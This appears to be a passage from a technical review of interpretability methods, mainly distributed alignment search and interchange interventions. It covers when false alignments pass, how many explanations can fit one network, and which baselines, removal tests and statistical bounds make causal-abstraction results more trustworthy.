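$$\text{answer} = (\text{correct sum} - n \times \text{carry}) + n \times V$$

In an ordinary run, the intermediate variable $V$ equals the carry, which is 1 or 0, and the two terms in $n$ cancel. When $n$ is 10, swapping $V$ has the same effect as swapping the carry in the usual method. When $n$ is 7, the same swap should turn 91 into 84, which doesn't match any sensible way of adding. The researchers trained maps for every $n$ from 1 to 9, and each succeeded on at least 96.6 per cent of swaps. Success with $n = 10$ is therefore weak evidence that the model carries tens at this location.

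Layer 20 is also fairly late for a carry. Feucht and colleagues found that this model already has the result of an addition just after the MLP in layer 18, so the map may simply be adding 10 to a finished sum. Llama could still compute a carry elsewhere. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) intervenes on the neurons that handle each digit in Llama 3 8B, and its results suggest that separate mechanisms deal with carries.

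### Plotting where the inputs lie

Because the larger maps work in a plane, the researchers could plot the whole plane. They moved a randomly chosen prompt to each point and recorded how the output changed.

Prompts with and without a carry form two separate clusters along one diagonal, both in a central region where the answer doesn't change. The regions that add or subtract 10 are further out, along the other diagonal. Moving a prompt from its own cluster to the other therefore leaves the answer unchanged. Only swapping the single coordinate chosen by the map, which mixes the two diagonals, moves a prompt into the outer regions. Similarly, in the two-neuron example, swapping both neurons does nothing, but swapping the diagonal changes the output. The gender experiment shows a similar pattern.

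For comparison, they plotted a feature that pythia-1b should use, whether the subject is singular or plural. Prompts with singular subjects lie in the region that produces singular verbs, and prompts with plural subjects lie in the region that produces plural verbs. The same direction can therefore both separate the inputs and change the output.

The researchers treat perpendicular directions as a sign of a parasite. But a linear map can stretch the plane and change its angles, so the positions of the clusters are a safer guide. If prompts from one class are moved to where the other class naturally lies, and the model's behavior on them doesn't change to match that class, the plane doesn't hold the variable in the way the algorithm requires. One faithful example is also too few to show how reliably the plots separate real features from parasites.

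### How far does this undermine results from rotations?

Most published DAS results use rotations, and no rotation passed a full test for a false algorithm in a trained language model in these experiments. The results for the carry also favour rotations, because rotations failed to align it while slightly more flexible maps gave what looks like a false pass. Anyone who responds to a low DAS score by allowing stretching as well as rotation therefore risks turning a correct rejection into a false pass.

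But rotations can also produce false passes. When the researchers repeated the gender experiment on GPT-2 medium, rotations did about as well as the larger class. At their best layer, rotations shifted the odds towards the target verb by a factor of about 12. In Qwen2-1.5B, the factors were about 8 for rotations and 17 for the larger class. These figures are for swaps of a single dimension. Many DAS experiments search much larger subspaces, which give a rotation more pairs of directions to combine. Makelov and colleagues found that their effect in the MLP became slightly stronger with 100 dimensions.

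The advice to search the residual stream doesn't solve the problem either. Searching there avoids the large ignored subspaces inside MLPs, but all the parasites described here were in the residual stream. Measuring how far a swap moves activations from their natural range may also miss parasites, because other inputs may often produce activity along the steering direction, so the swapped activations can stay within that range.

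The risk of a false pass is probably greatest for true-or-false variables, the only kind that the two theorems cover. A parasite for the starting month in "six months after August" would have to link 12 values to 12 different changes in the answer, and a rotation would have to do this without stretching anything. A high score is harder to get by accident for such a variable than for a carry, a name's position or whether two objects match.

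## Can several different alignments pass for one network?

Joining unrelated directions is one way to make an unwanted alignment pass, but even without such tricks a network often has more than one passing explanation. The alternatives can differ in three ways:

- **One algorithm at several places.** Suppose neuron $a$ copies the input, neuron $b$ copies $a$, and the output copies $b$. A variable that stores the input passes at either neuron.
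- **Several algorithms at the same place.** When Llama answers month questions, the same subspace supports both "resulting month" and "sum of the two numbers".
- **Several circuits with the same behaviour.** In the earlier network whose output is the larger of two identical neurons, we can delete either neuron and the other still gives every answer.

Two algorithms that pass can both be true of the network. Both descriptions of Llama are true, for example, because the month follows from the sum. But two passing algorithms can also make conflicting claims about how the network works, and we can't tell from the scores alone whether they do.

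### Counting the explanations of a small network

Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the data can determine it uniquely. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether explanations of neural networks are identifiable, meaning that the usual tests single out one explanation. They used networks small enough to check the candidate explanations one by one. They trained the first, which had two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output, to compute XOR from slightly noisy bits.

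One study compared two ways of mapping an algorithm onto a network. In "where-then-what", the researcher first finds a circuit that still gives the right answers when the rest of the network is deleted, then assigns a logic gate to each of its neurons so that the gates fit the activations at every step. In "what-then-where", the researcher starts with an algorithm and looks for neurons that match its variables with an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 100 per cent. Distributed alignment search (DAS) uses this second approach.

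| | Where-then-what | What-then-where |
|---|---|---|
| The XOR network | 85 circuits, with 45,543 interpretations in total | 159 alignments for two algorithms |
| Median with 2 neurons per hidden layer | 38 interpretations | 8 alignments |
| Median with 5 neurons per hidden layer | 910,000 interpretations | 3,700 alignments |
| Networks with exactly one | None | Under 2% |

The medians come from networks trained on a range of logic gates. (A diagram in the paper gives 25 interpretations for the XOR network, which doesn't match the text.)

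These totals overstate the number of rival explanations. A circuit counts even if it includes connections it doesn't need, so the same working core can be counted many times with different unneeded connections. Méloux and colleagues also call two explanations incompatible if they place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. By that standard, the chain of copying neurons has two incompatible explanations, although both are true.

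Two different algorithms also passed in the same XOR network, which is harder to dismiss. One computes "$A$ or $B$" and "not both", then checks that both are true. The other computes "$A$ but not $B$" and "$B$ but not $A$", then checks whether either is true. Méloux and colleagues tried only these two on this network, out of 56 that can be written with a few simple gates.

Networks trained on several gates at once had fewer explanations, though there was no clear drop beyond four gates. A larger network, trained to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, still had 3,209 passing circuits in its last few layers alone. Nobody can run an exhaustive count on a language model, so we don't know how these numbers carry over to one.

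### Circuits that can stand in for each other

In the network with two identical neurons, $m$ and $b$, a preference for small circuits doesn't identify a unique circuit. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) works through this network in an appendix. Three circuits reproduce every answer: $m$ alone, $b$ alone, and both together. The first two are equally small, and no rule that treats the neurons alike can choose between them.

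Interventions can tell the candidate circuits apart. If the input is 0 and we set $m$ to 1, the network outputs 1, but the circuit containing only $b$ predicts 0. Setting $b$ to 1 rules out the circuit containing only $m$ in the same way, so only the circuit with both neurons remains. If at least one candidate is exactly right, adding tests can only shrink the set of candidates that pass. In a large network, however, nobody knows beforehand which interventions will separate the candidates.

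Something similar happens in real language models. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) used questions such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" The answer is Scar, and the intermediate step is Simba. For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from a simpler question about the intermediate step. In three small models, this made the model prefer the intermediate answer for 28 of 32 questions, while replacing the activations of 12 random neurons never did.

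Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. For 17 of the 28 questions, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the preferred answer. But this needn't mean the model has two separate mechanisms. Suppose the right answer leads by 2.5 points and each of six neurons can reduce the lead by 1. Any three neurons are then enough to change the answer, which gives 20 sufficient sets of three and 10 pairs of sets that don't overlap. If the lead were 5.5 points, it would take all six neurons.

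The data fit this picture fairly well. The neurons' effects were roughly additive, and non-overlapping subsets existed for 13 of the 15 questions where the lead was below 4, but for only 4 of the 13 where it was higher. Yavuz chose that cutoff after seeing some of the results, so the pattern needs a fresh test.

### When two inputs always agree

An alignment can also name the wrong cause because of the inputs the researcher chose. Take a network with two inputs, $X_1$ and $X_2$, in which

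$$X_3 = X_1, \qquad X_4 = X_2, \qquad X_5 = X_3$$

and $X_5$ is the output. $X_2$ plainly has no effect on the output. Now suppose that the only inputs we ever consider are (0, 0) and (1, 1).

The proposed algorithm copies $Y_1$ to $Y_2$ and $Y_2$ to $Y_3$. We assign $Y_1$ to $X_2$ (the wrong input), $Y_2$ to $X_3$, and $Y_3$ to $X_5$. On both inputs, the network and the algorithm agree about all three variables. They also agree when we set the intermediate variable. For example, on the input (0, 0), setting $X_3$ to 1 changes the network's output to 1, and setting $Y_2$ to 1 does the same in the algorithm. The false claim that $X_2$ causes the output therefore passes both checks.

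| Test | Algorithm's output | Network's output |
|---|---|---|
| Input (1, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| Input (0, 0), with $X_3$ set to 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Input (1, 0) | 0 | 1 |
| Input (0, 0), with $X_2$ set to 1 | 1 | 0 |

Either of the last two tests exposes the mistake. The third adds an input on which $X_1$ and $X_2$ differ. The fourth adds an intervention on an input variable, which experimenters often leave out because they are looking for intermediate steps. This intervention also creates a mixed input, (0, 1), so anyone who thinks mixed inputs are irrelevant will probably object to both tests.

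Someone could defend the alignment by limiting the claim to cases where the two inputs are equal. It would then make no wrong predictions, but a reader who wanted to know how the network works would still learn something false. They could discover the error by checking the wiring, since no path leads from $X_2$ to the output, but the definition of constructive abstraction doesn't require this check.

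Adding inputs doesn't guarantee that an explanation will hold everywhere either. For any finite list of inputs, we can design a second network that matches the first on the list but differs on an input outside it. Extra inputs can still separate particular rival explanations, such as "$X_1$ is the cause" and "$X_2$ is the cause", provided that someone has thought of both.

### Differences that don't matter

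Some alignments look different but are equivalent. If two runs of DAS find the same subspace but return different axes for it, their matrices $Q$ will differ, but the projection $QQ^{\top}$ will be the same, and so will every swap.

The main theorem in *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* generalises this point. Suppose each high-level variable has its own block of coordinates. We can re-describe the values inside each block in any invertible way and rearrange the coordinates without breaking any constructive abstraction built on those blocks, as long as we update the alignment to match. Any other re-description breaks at least one such abstraction.

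For example, take two bits, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each in its own block, and re-describe them as

$$y_1 = [x_1 \neq x_2], \qquad y_2 = x_2$$

This loses no information. But to set $x_1$ to 0, we now have to set the cell $y_1$ to the current value of $y_2$ instead of a fixed value. Reading $x_1$ also requires both new coordinates, one of which is needed to read $x_2$, so the two variables can't have separate cells.

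The translation that recovered "second pair equal" from the earlier circuit for hierarchical equality involves the same kind of mixing, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the circuit and the usual pair-checking algorithm are the same explanation in different coordinates. It also doesn't prove that they are competing explanations, since a re-description that mixes blocks can still preserve a particular abstraction.

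A small experiment tested whether interventions carry over between separately trained autoencoders, networks that compress data into a few numbers and then reconstruct it. The researchers trained a reference autoencoder and ten others on artificial data, then kept the four of those ten that reconstructed the data accurately. They designed edits to one block in the reference model and translated them to the matching block in each of the four. The normalised error was at most 0.012, compared with about 0.007 in the reference model. The autoencoders' design matched how the researchers had generated the data, and the theorem assumes the right blocks are already known, so neither result helps much with finding the blocks in a language model.

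Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, try to avoid choosing an explanation. They call two explanations equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. To compare two networks, they make variants of each by changing components that don't affect its behaviour on the task. They then use linear maps to check whether a network's activations resemble those of its own variants more closely than those of the other network.

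If the two networks use the same algorithm, each comparison should be like a coin toss, so the score is close to 1. If a network always resembles its own variant more, the score is 0.

They tested the method on 600 transformers built to check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Each used one of six known algorithms, four based on sorting and two on counting. Pairs of networks with the same algorithm scored high. The average was 0.43 among the sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting, so the score also reflected how closely the algorithms were related.

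On indirect object identification, scores averaged 0.73 within the Pythia family and 0.92 within the GPT-2 family, but only 0.13 between the two. This agrees with earlier studies that found different circuits in the two families, but Sun and Toneva relied on those studies to decide which components they could safely change to make variants of a model. If several circuits qualify for one model, the choice of circuit could affect the variants and therefore the score. Sun and Toneva also prove that similar activations imply equivalent explanations only up to a margin, which grows with the variety of networks that can implement each explanation. The comparison may therefore be uninformative for a very coarse algorithm.

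### Is it a defect if several explanations pass?

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats the existence of several passing alignments as a problem. If incompatible explanations fit the same evidence equally well, a researcher's choice among them depends on incidental details of the method, and the chosen explanation may fail on new data. Larger samples don't fix this, because the explanations would still fit equally well. The paper recommends reporting all the passing explanations instead of picking one arbitrarily.

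Geiger and colleagues are more permissive, pointing out that people commonly describe one computation at several levels of detail. For example, the same neural network training program can be correctly described as running stochastic gradient descent, a version of it called Adam, or Adam with a particular learning rate. Méloux and colleagues also consider a pragmatic view, on which several explanations are acceptable if each one supports prediction and control. They mention classical mechanics, whose Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations posit different entities but make identical predictions.

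A difference in level of detail explains why both the month and the sum fit Llama. It doesn't explain why both XOR algorithms fit one network, because neither is a coarser version of the other. Geiger and colleagues can accept that a network implements both algorithms. But they judge an explanation by how well it predicts behaviour on new inputs, so they too would need a case where the two algorithms predict different behaviour. Either algorithm may be enough for someone who only wants to change the network's current outputs, but someone who wants to predict what it will do after further training has to choose between them.

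If we can get one algorithm from the other by removing or merging variables, the two are compatible, and we don't need an experiment to compare them. When the same variable passes at two places, we can learn how the places are related by swapping in values at both at once, each from a different source input. For example, each neuron passes on its own both in the chain where $b$ copies $a$ and in the earlier network that computes $a + b - x$. When we swap both neurons in the chain, the output follows the source used for $b$, because $b$ comes later and overrides $a$. In the other network, the output depends on both sources, so the neurons are not two stages of one route as they are in the chain.

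A useful test for two circuits is to run each on the inputs used to extract the other. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* applies this test to a task in which Pythia models continue a repeated sequence of words. It extracted 75 circuits from five models, using common words for some and rarer words for others. Connections found only with one group of words also helped with the others, and interchange interventions between the groups worked. This suggests that the models don't handle rare words in a separate way, although the circuits had noticeably different connections. Much of that variation came from the extraction method, since even repeated extractions with words of similar frequency gave different circuits.

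Two details make this result more convincing. First, the study kept only the specific connections in each circuit, because keeping every outgoing connection from the same components raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points and hid the differences. Second, it tested small transformers trained to follow one of two rules depending on a cue. Direct ablation confirmed that the rules used different components in six of them, and the same tests found two distinct mechanisms in those six. For the Pythia models, the transfer test could still have missed accuracy differences smaller than about 1 to 3 percentage points, and the study didn't look for differences between token positions or between features inside a component.

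## Which further checks make a passed test more informative?

A false alignment can pass a test for several reasons, and no single check covers them all. The map may compute the algorithm itself instead of finding it in the network, or it may combine two unrelated directions in the network's activations. The test inputs may be too similar, or the researchers may have tried many locations and reported only the best one.

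### Arbitrary labels and untrained networks

A powerful enough search might make a network produce any output. In *CausalGym*, Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024) test for this with control tasks, an idea from research on probes. Their benchmark has 29 tasks on English grammar, and each method finds a single direction to swap. In one task, swapping the gender of the subject should change the next word from "he" to "she". The control task keeps the two groups of sentences but replaces "he" with "dog" and "she" with "give". The network would not have learned to connect male subjects with "dog", so any success on the control task comes from the search.

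They score a swap by how much it raises the log odds of the source's word over the base's word. Selectivity is the score on the real task minus the score on the control. These are the averages for the Pythia model with 1 billion parameters:

| Method | Score | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|
| DAS | 10.74 | 3.34 |
| Linear probe | 3.66 | 4.24 |
| Difference between class averages | 3.17 | 3.09 |

DAS has by far the highest score but is less selective than the probe. The probe's selectivity exceeds its score because its swaps sometimes pushed the control words in the wrong direction. Part of the gap in scores comes from a bug in the released code. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, found that the code mixes up the base and source token positions, which matters on 19 of the 29 tasks. Fixing this raised the scores of the probes and class averages on those tasks, but DAS still scored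 highest.

In the control task, only the output words are arbitrary, so DAS can still use a real distinction, the subject's gender. A parasite feature could therefore have good selectivity if some direction easily steers the model toward the real answer but no direction does the same for "dog".

The other common baseline repeats the whole search on the same architecture with random weights, using the same map class and amount of training. This exposes maps that compute the algorithm themselves, like those Sutter and colleagues used to reach 100 per cent on untrained language models. But a low score on random weights doesn't rule out parasites either, because an untrained network lacks the gender and verb-number directions that such a map would join.

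### Comparing one direction with the whole vector

Neither baseline shows whether one particular place in the trained network matters. To test this, Tanyel and Ayvaz compare the learned swap with a swap of the entire activation vector at the same place. The full swap isn't learned, so its effect comes from the network alone.

A single direction often has a larger effect than the whole vector. For small changes, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole, so if the whole vector moves the answer by 1 and one direction moves it by 3, the remaining directions must move it by −2. The usual training objective for DAS keeps rewarding larger effects, so it favours such directions. On CausalGym, the median ratio of DAS's score to the whole vector's was between 2.1 and 3.1, depending on model size. When Tanyel and Ayvaz changed only the objective, to match the whole vector's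 effect, most of the excess disappeared.

If swapping a direction does better than swapping the whole vector, that doesn't prove the direction is wrong. The residual-stream direction that Makelov and colleagues considered faithful also did better than its whole vector. The comparison is suitable only for pairs of inputs where the swap should produce the source's own answer. If a swap should change a city's country but not its continent, swapping the whole vector ought to fail because it can change the continent too.

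### New inputs, templates and values

Testing on new data can show that a map has memorised its training examples, but only if the inputs themselves are new, not just the pairs. A hundred inputs make 10,000 ordered pairs. If a researcher sets aside 30 per cent of the pairs at random for testing, nearly every input in them will also have appeared in training. *Beyond the Readout* (2026), a study of arithmetic on text and images, avoids this by first splitting the inputs (70 per cent for training, 15 for validation and 15 for testing) and then forming pairs only within each part.

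New inputs from the same template are still a mild test. In *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions*, Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald (2025) trained one-dimensional DAS on Pythia models using six grammatical constructions, then tested it on a seventh. "I know who the man liked" and "It was the boy that the man liked" are examples of such constructions. In both, the object of "liked" has moved to an earlier place and left a gap.

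They also tested the trained directions on two control tasks without gaps, one on subject–verb agreement and one on verbs that do or don't take an object. The second had the same possible next tokens as some gap sentences (a full stop or "him"), because a direction that merely made a full stop more likely would also seem to transfer. In sentences with one clause, transfer to the held-out constructions was significantly stronger than to either control at every position, after correction for multiple comparisons.

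Transfer was noticeably weaker for embedded questions and relative clauses. Boguraev and colleagues suggest that these constructions may use different mechanisms, or that transfer may work better in one direction than the other. A failure to transfer therefore limits the claim but doesn't show that the original alignment was false. Successful transfer is also limited evidence, since the parasite that joined topic and sentiment worked on new words too.

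### Removing what the search found

If the network depends on a subspace, removing that subspace should hurt the network's performance. This check distinguishes subspaces the network normally uses from those that can control the answer but aren't normally used. In Llama, removing the subspace thought to hold the carry hardly affected addition, which counted against that interpretation.

Removing almost any part of a network can do some damage, so a removal test needs a comparison. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) compares removing selected components with removing the same number of others. It measures the damage on a compositional task and on the two simpler tasks that make it up. The difference in damage between the selected components and the others varied from task to task.

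A small drop is ambiguous because networks can compensate, as the earlier network with a stand-in neuron does. Liu and Chen (2026) point out in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* that later components may also compensate in language models.

They also left the network intact and excluded the subspace from a new search. In Pythia-6.9B, they excluded the direction that DAS had found and the largest principal component. The second search still produced the intended answer in 24 to 33 per cent of cases, on average, across three tasks. When they excluded 32 components, this fell to between 1 and 9 per cent. At least one other direction could therefore carry the variable, so saying that the variable is "in" the first direction would claim too much.

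### Are the swapped activations close to natural ones?

Swaps often create activations that no input produces, so it seems sensible to distrust a success when the swapped vector lies far from any natural one. Grant and colleagues found some support for this in an artificial task, where that distance accounted for 73 per cent of the variation in how well a map transferred to new classes.

But the distance to the nearest natural neighbour doesn't identify which successes used the wrong mechanism. Liu and Chen tested this by planting hidden pathways in four language models. The pathways are inactive on every prompt in the dataset, but a swap can activate them and so produce the expected answer. Switching them off shows which successes depended on them. On a task with "he" and "she", a success that used a planted pathway was further from its nearest natural neighbour than one that didn't only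 21 to 46 per cent of the time, depending on the model and the kind of pathway, which is worse than guessing. A plausible reason is that a small change was enough to activate a planted pathway, while genuine successes often needed a larger one.

Their alternative is to rerun the swap while forcing each later MLP neuron to stay within the range it has on natural runs with the same answer, then measure how much of the model's preference for that answer disappears. In the same kind of comparison, this test identified the planted pathway 82 to 100 per cent of the time when individual neurons left their usual range. When every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unnatural, it did so 39 to 70 per cent of the time in the three larger models.

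In Liu and Chen's test, fewer than 1 per cent of successful ordinary swaps in unmodified models relied on neurons outside their range. But the test covers only MLP neurons at the last token, so it can't detect effects that run through the attention patterns. Tanyel and Ayvaz found such effects in places where DAS had an effect but swapping the whole vector had none. Freezing the attention patterns there removed 75 per cent of DAS's total effect.

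### Limits set before the search

A researcher can also reduce false passes by declaring in advance which maps are allowed, such as rotations with one dimension per variable. This stops anyone from responding to a low score by trying more flexible maps until one passes. The permitted maps can still produce false passes, because even a single direction can pass the test when the network doesn't normally use it to represent the variable.

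*Theoretical Linguistics Constrains Hypothesis-Driven Causal Abstraction in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Salhan and Voudouris, 2025) proposes narrowing the choice of map further by allowing only subspaces that fit known linguistic rules. One example is the rule by which "n" before "g" becomes the "ng" sound in "sing". If a network has a feature for this rule, turning it off should give "senge" with a plain "n", and turning it on before a "d" should produce the "ng" sound where it doesn't belong. The rule fixes these predictions before anyone looks inside the network. But it doesn't indicate which directions of an activation vector to search, so it constrains the algorithm more tightly than the map.

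The strictest option is to avoid learning a map. *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (Asiaee, 2026) keeps some of a layer's neurons and replaces each of the others with a constant or a linear function of the kept ones. For example, if the next layer computes $2a_1 + 3a_2 + 1$ and we replace $a_2$ with its average of 4, the result is $2a_1 + 13$. The smaller network is the high-level model. Each of its neurons in that layer corresponds to the same neuron in the original network, so there is no learned map to overfit.

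Asiaee also proves a lower limit on IIA, which here means how often the two networks choose the same class after a swap. Let $D$ be the average squared change in the output scores caused by the reduction. If the original network's top class always leads by at least $\gamma$, then

$$\mathrm{IIA} \ge 1 - \frac{4D}{\gamma^2}$$

With a lead of 2 and a $D$ of 0.05, IIA is at least 95 per cent. The guarantee is weak when the lead is small, because a tiny change can then alter the answer.

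Even with fixed maps, researchers must still choose the neurons, and that choice can depend on the scale of the activations even when the scale is irrelevant. In many networks, a neuron's activation can be multiplied by 10 and its outgoing weights divided by 10 without changing what the network computes. But this rescaling can change which neurons a method keeps if it selects those with the highest variance. Across rescaled copies of one network, the overlap between the sets this method kept fell to about what random selection would give. Selecting neurons by a score that also accounts for the outgoing weights kept the same ones every time.

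This approach avoids contrived maps by giving up most of the interpretation. It can show that 256 neurons are enough to preserve a network's behaviour under swaps, but it doesn't match those neurons to variables such as "first pair equal".

### Reporting the best of many locations

Suppose a researcher tests 36 locations, as in the early BERT study, with 100 swaps at each. If the true accuracy is 80 per cent everywhere and the errors are independent, the best location will score about 88 per cent by luck. Trying several subspace sizes and random starts inflates the best score further. The simplest remedy is to choose the location on one set of pairs and report its score on another. CausalGym instead uses the same 100 examples to pick the best position in each layer and to score it.

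A published direction for sentiment in Pythia-1.4B scored 109.8 per cent at its best layer, where swapping the whole state scores exactly 100. Tanyel and Ayvaz reran the code from three random starts and got 114.7 per cent, with a range of 85 to 137 once they allowed for the choice of layer. Because that range includes 100, the direction's apparent advantage over the whole state may be due to chance.

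Asiaee's *Certified Interventional Fidelity* gives bounds that allow for such choices. The researcher first declares which inputs and which interventions the claim is about, and a score between 0 and 1 for each test. The quantity to estimate is the average score over that whole population. If the number of tests $n$ is fixed in advance, the estimate is within

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

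of the true average with probability at least $1-\delta$. Someone who keeps checking the score and stops when it looks good gets many chances to be wrong. Asiaee therefore divides the permitted error among all possible stopping points, giving the $n$th one a share of $6\delta/(\pi^2n^2)$. These shares add up to $\delta$. To cover $K$ candidate alignments, we divide $\delta$ by $K$ as well. With 1,000 swaps per alignment and 95 per cent confidence, the margins are:

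| Procedure | One alignment | Best of 36 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of swaps fixed in advance | ±4.3 points | ±6.0 points |
| Score checked after every swap | ±9.5 points | ±10.4 points |

A second method gives narrower bounds when the scores vary little. For each possible value of the true average, we imagine a gambler who starts with £1 and bets against that value at fair odds. If the value is correct, the chance that the gambler ever reaches £20 is at most 5 per cent. We can therefore rule out every value whose gambler reaches £20, however often we check the scores.

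Asiaee tried both methods on a small network that reads handwritten digits, after reducing one layer from 512 neurons to 256. When each retained neuron had a 10 per cent chance of being swapped, the best reduced network agreed with the original about 99 per cent of the time. The betting method certified at least 90 per cent agreement after 64 tests, while the simpler bound needed 1,141. The betting method also certified, after 357 tests, that a circuit of 13 heads in GPT-2 small recovers at least 95 per cent of the model's behaviour on indirect object identification, which the simpler bound couldn't do within 2,000 tests.

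Researchers may also concentrate on swaps that seem likely to fail. To avoid skewing the average, they mix these with ordinary random swaps and give less weight to the kinds they oversampled. In one comparison, sampling guided by past failures took a median of 3,800 tests to certify a good score, while plain random sampling took 1,217.

The bounds apply only to the declared interventions. When Asiaee raised the chance of swapping each neuron to 50 per cent, the reduction's score fell from 99 per cent to 69 per cent. The bounds also do not correct a poor choice of score. A parasite that passes 97 per cent of swaps can still be certified, as can a score barely above a dead neuron's.

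### A worked report

One of Tanyel and Ayvaz's results can serve as an example to follow. Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, reads a movie review and predicts "great" or "terrible". The positive and negative versions of the review differ in an adjective and a verb.

| Item | Report |
|---|---|
| Algorithm | One variable, the review's sentiment, determines the answer |
| Cell | One direction of the residual stream after layer 8; everything else is unmapped and runs normally |
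| Position | The adjective, "sweet" in the example |
| Map class | Rotations, one dimension, trained with the usual DAS objective; average of three training runs |
| Interventions | 100 test pairs: 50 pairs of reviews, each used in both directions |
| Result | The swap moves the answer 0.53 times as far as replacing the whole review |
| Baseline | Swapping the whole vector there: 0.54 (95% interval 0.51 to 0.57) |
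| Scope | This model and this template; the interval doesn't allow for having picked this location from many |

The direction has about as much effect as the whole vector, so this result supports the claim that the adjective's position carries part of the sentiment at this layer. A fuller report would add results from a new template, a removal test and a network with random weights.

At the verb, two layers later, the DAS direction has a larger effect, 0.86, but swapping the whole vector there has an effect of only 0.10. Without this baseline, the verb would look like the better location. Freezing attention also removes 89 per cent of the direction's effect.
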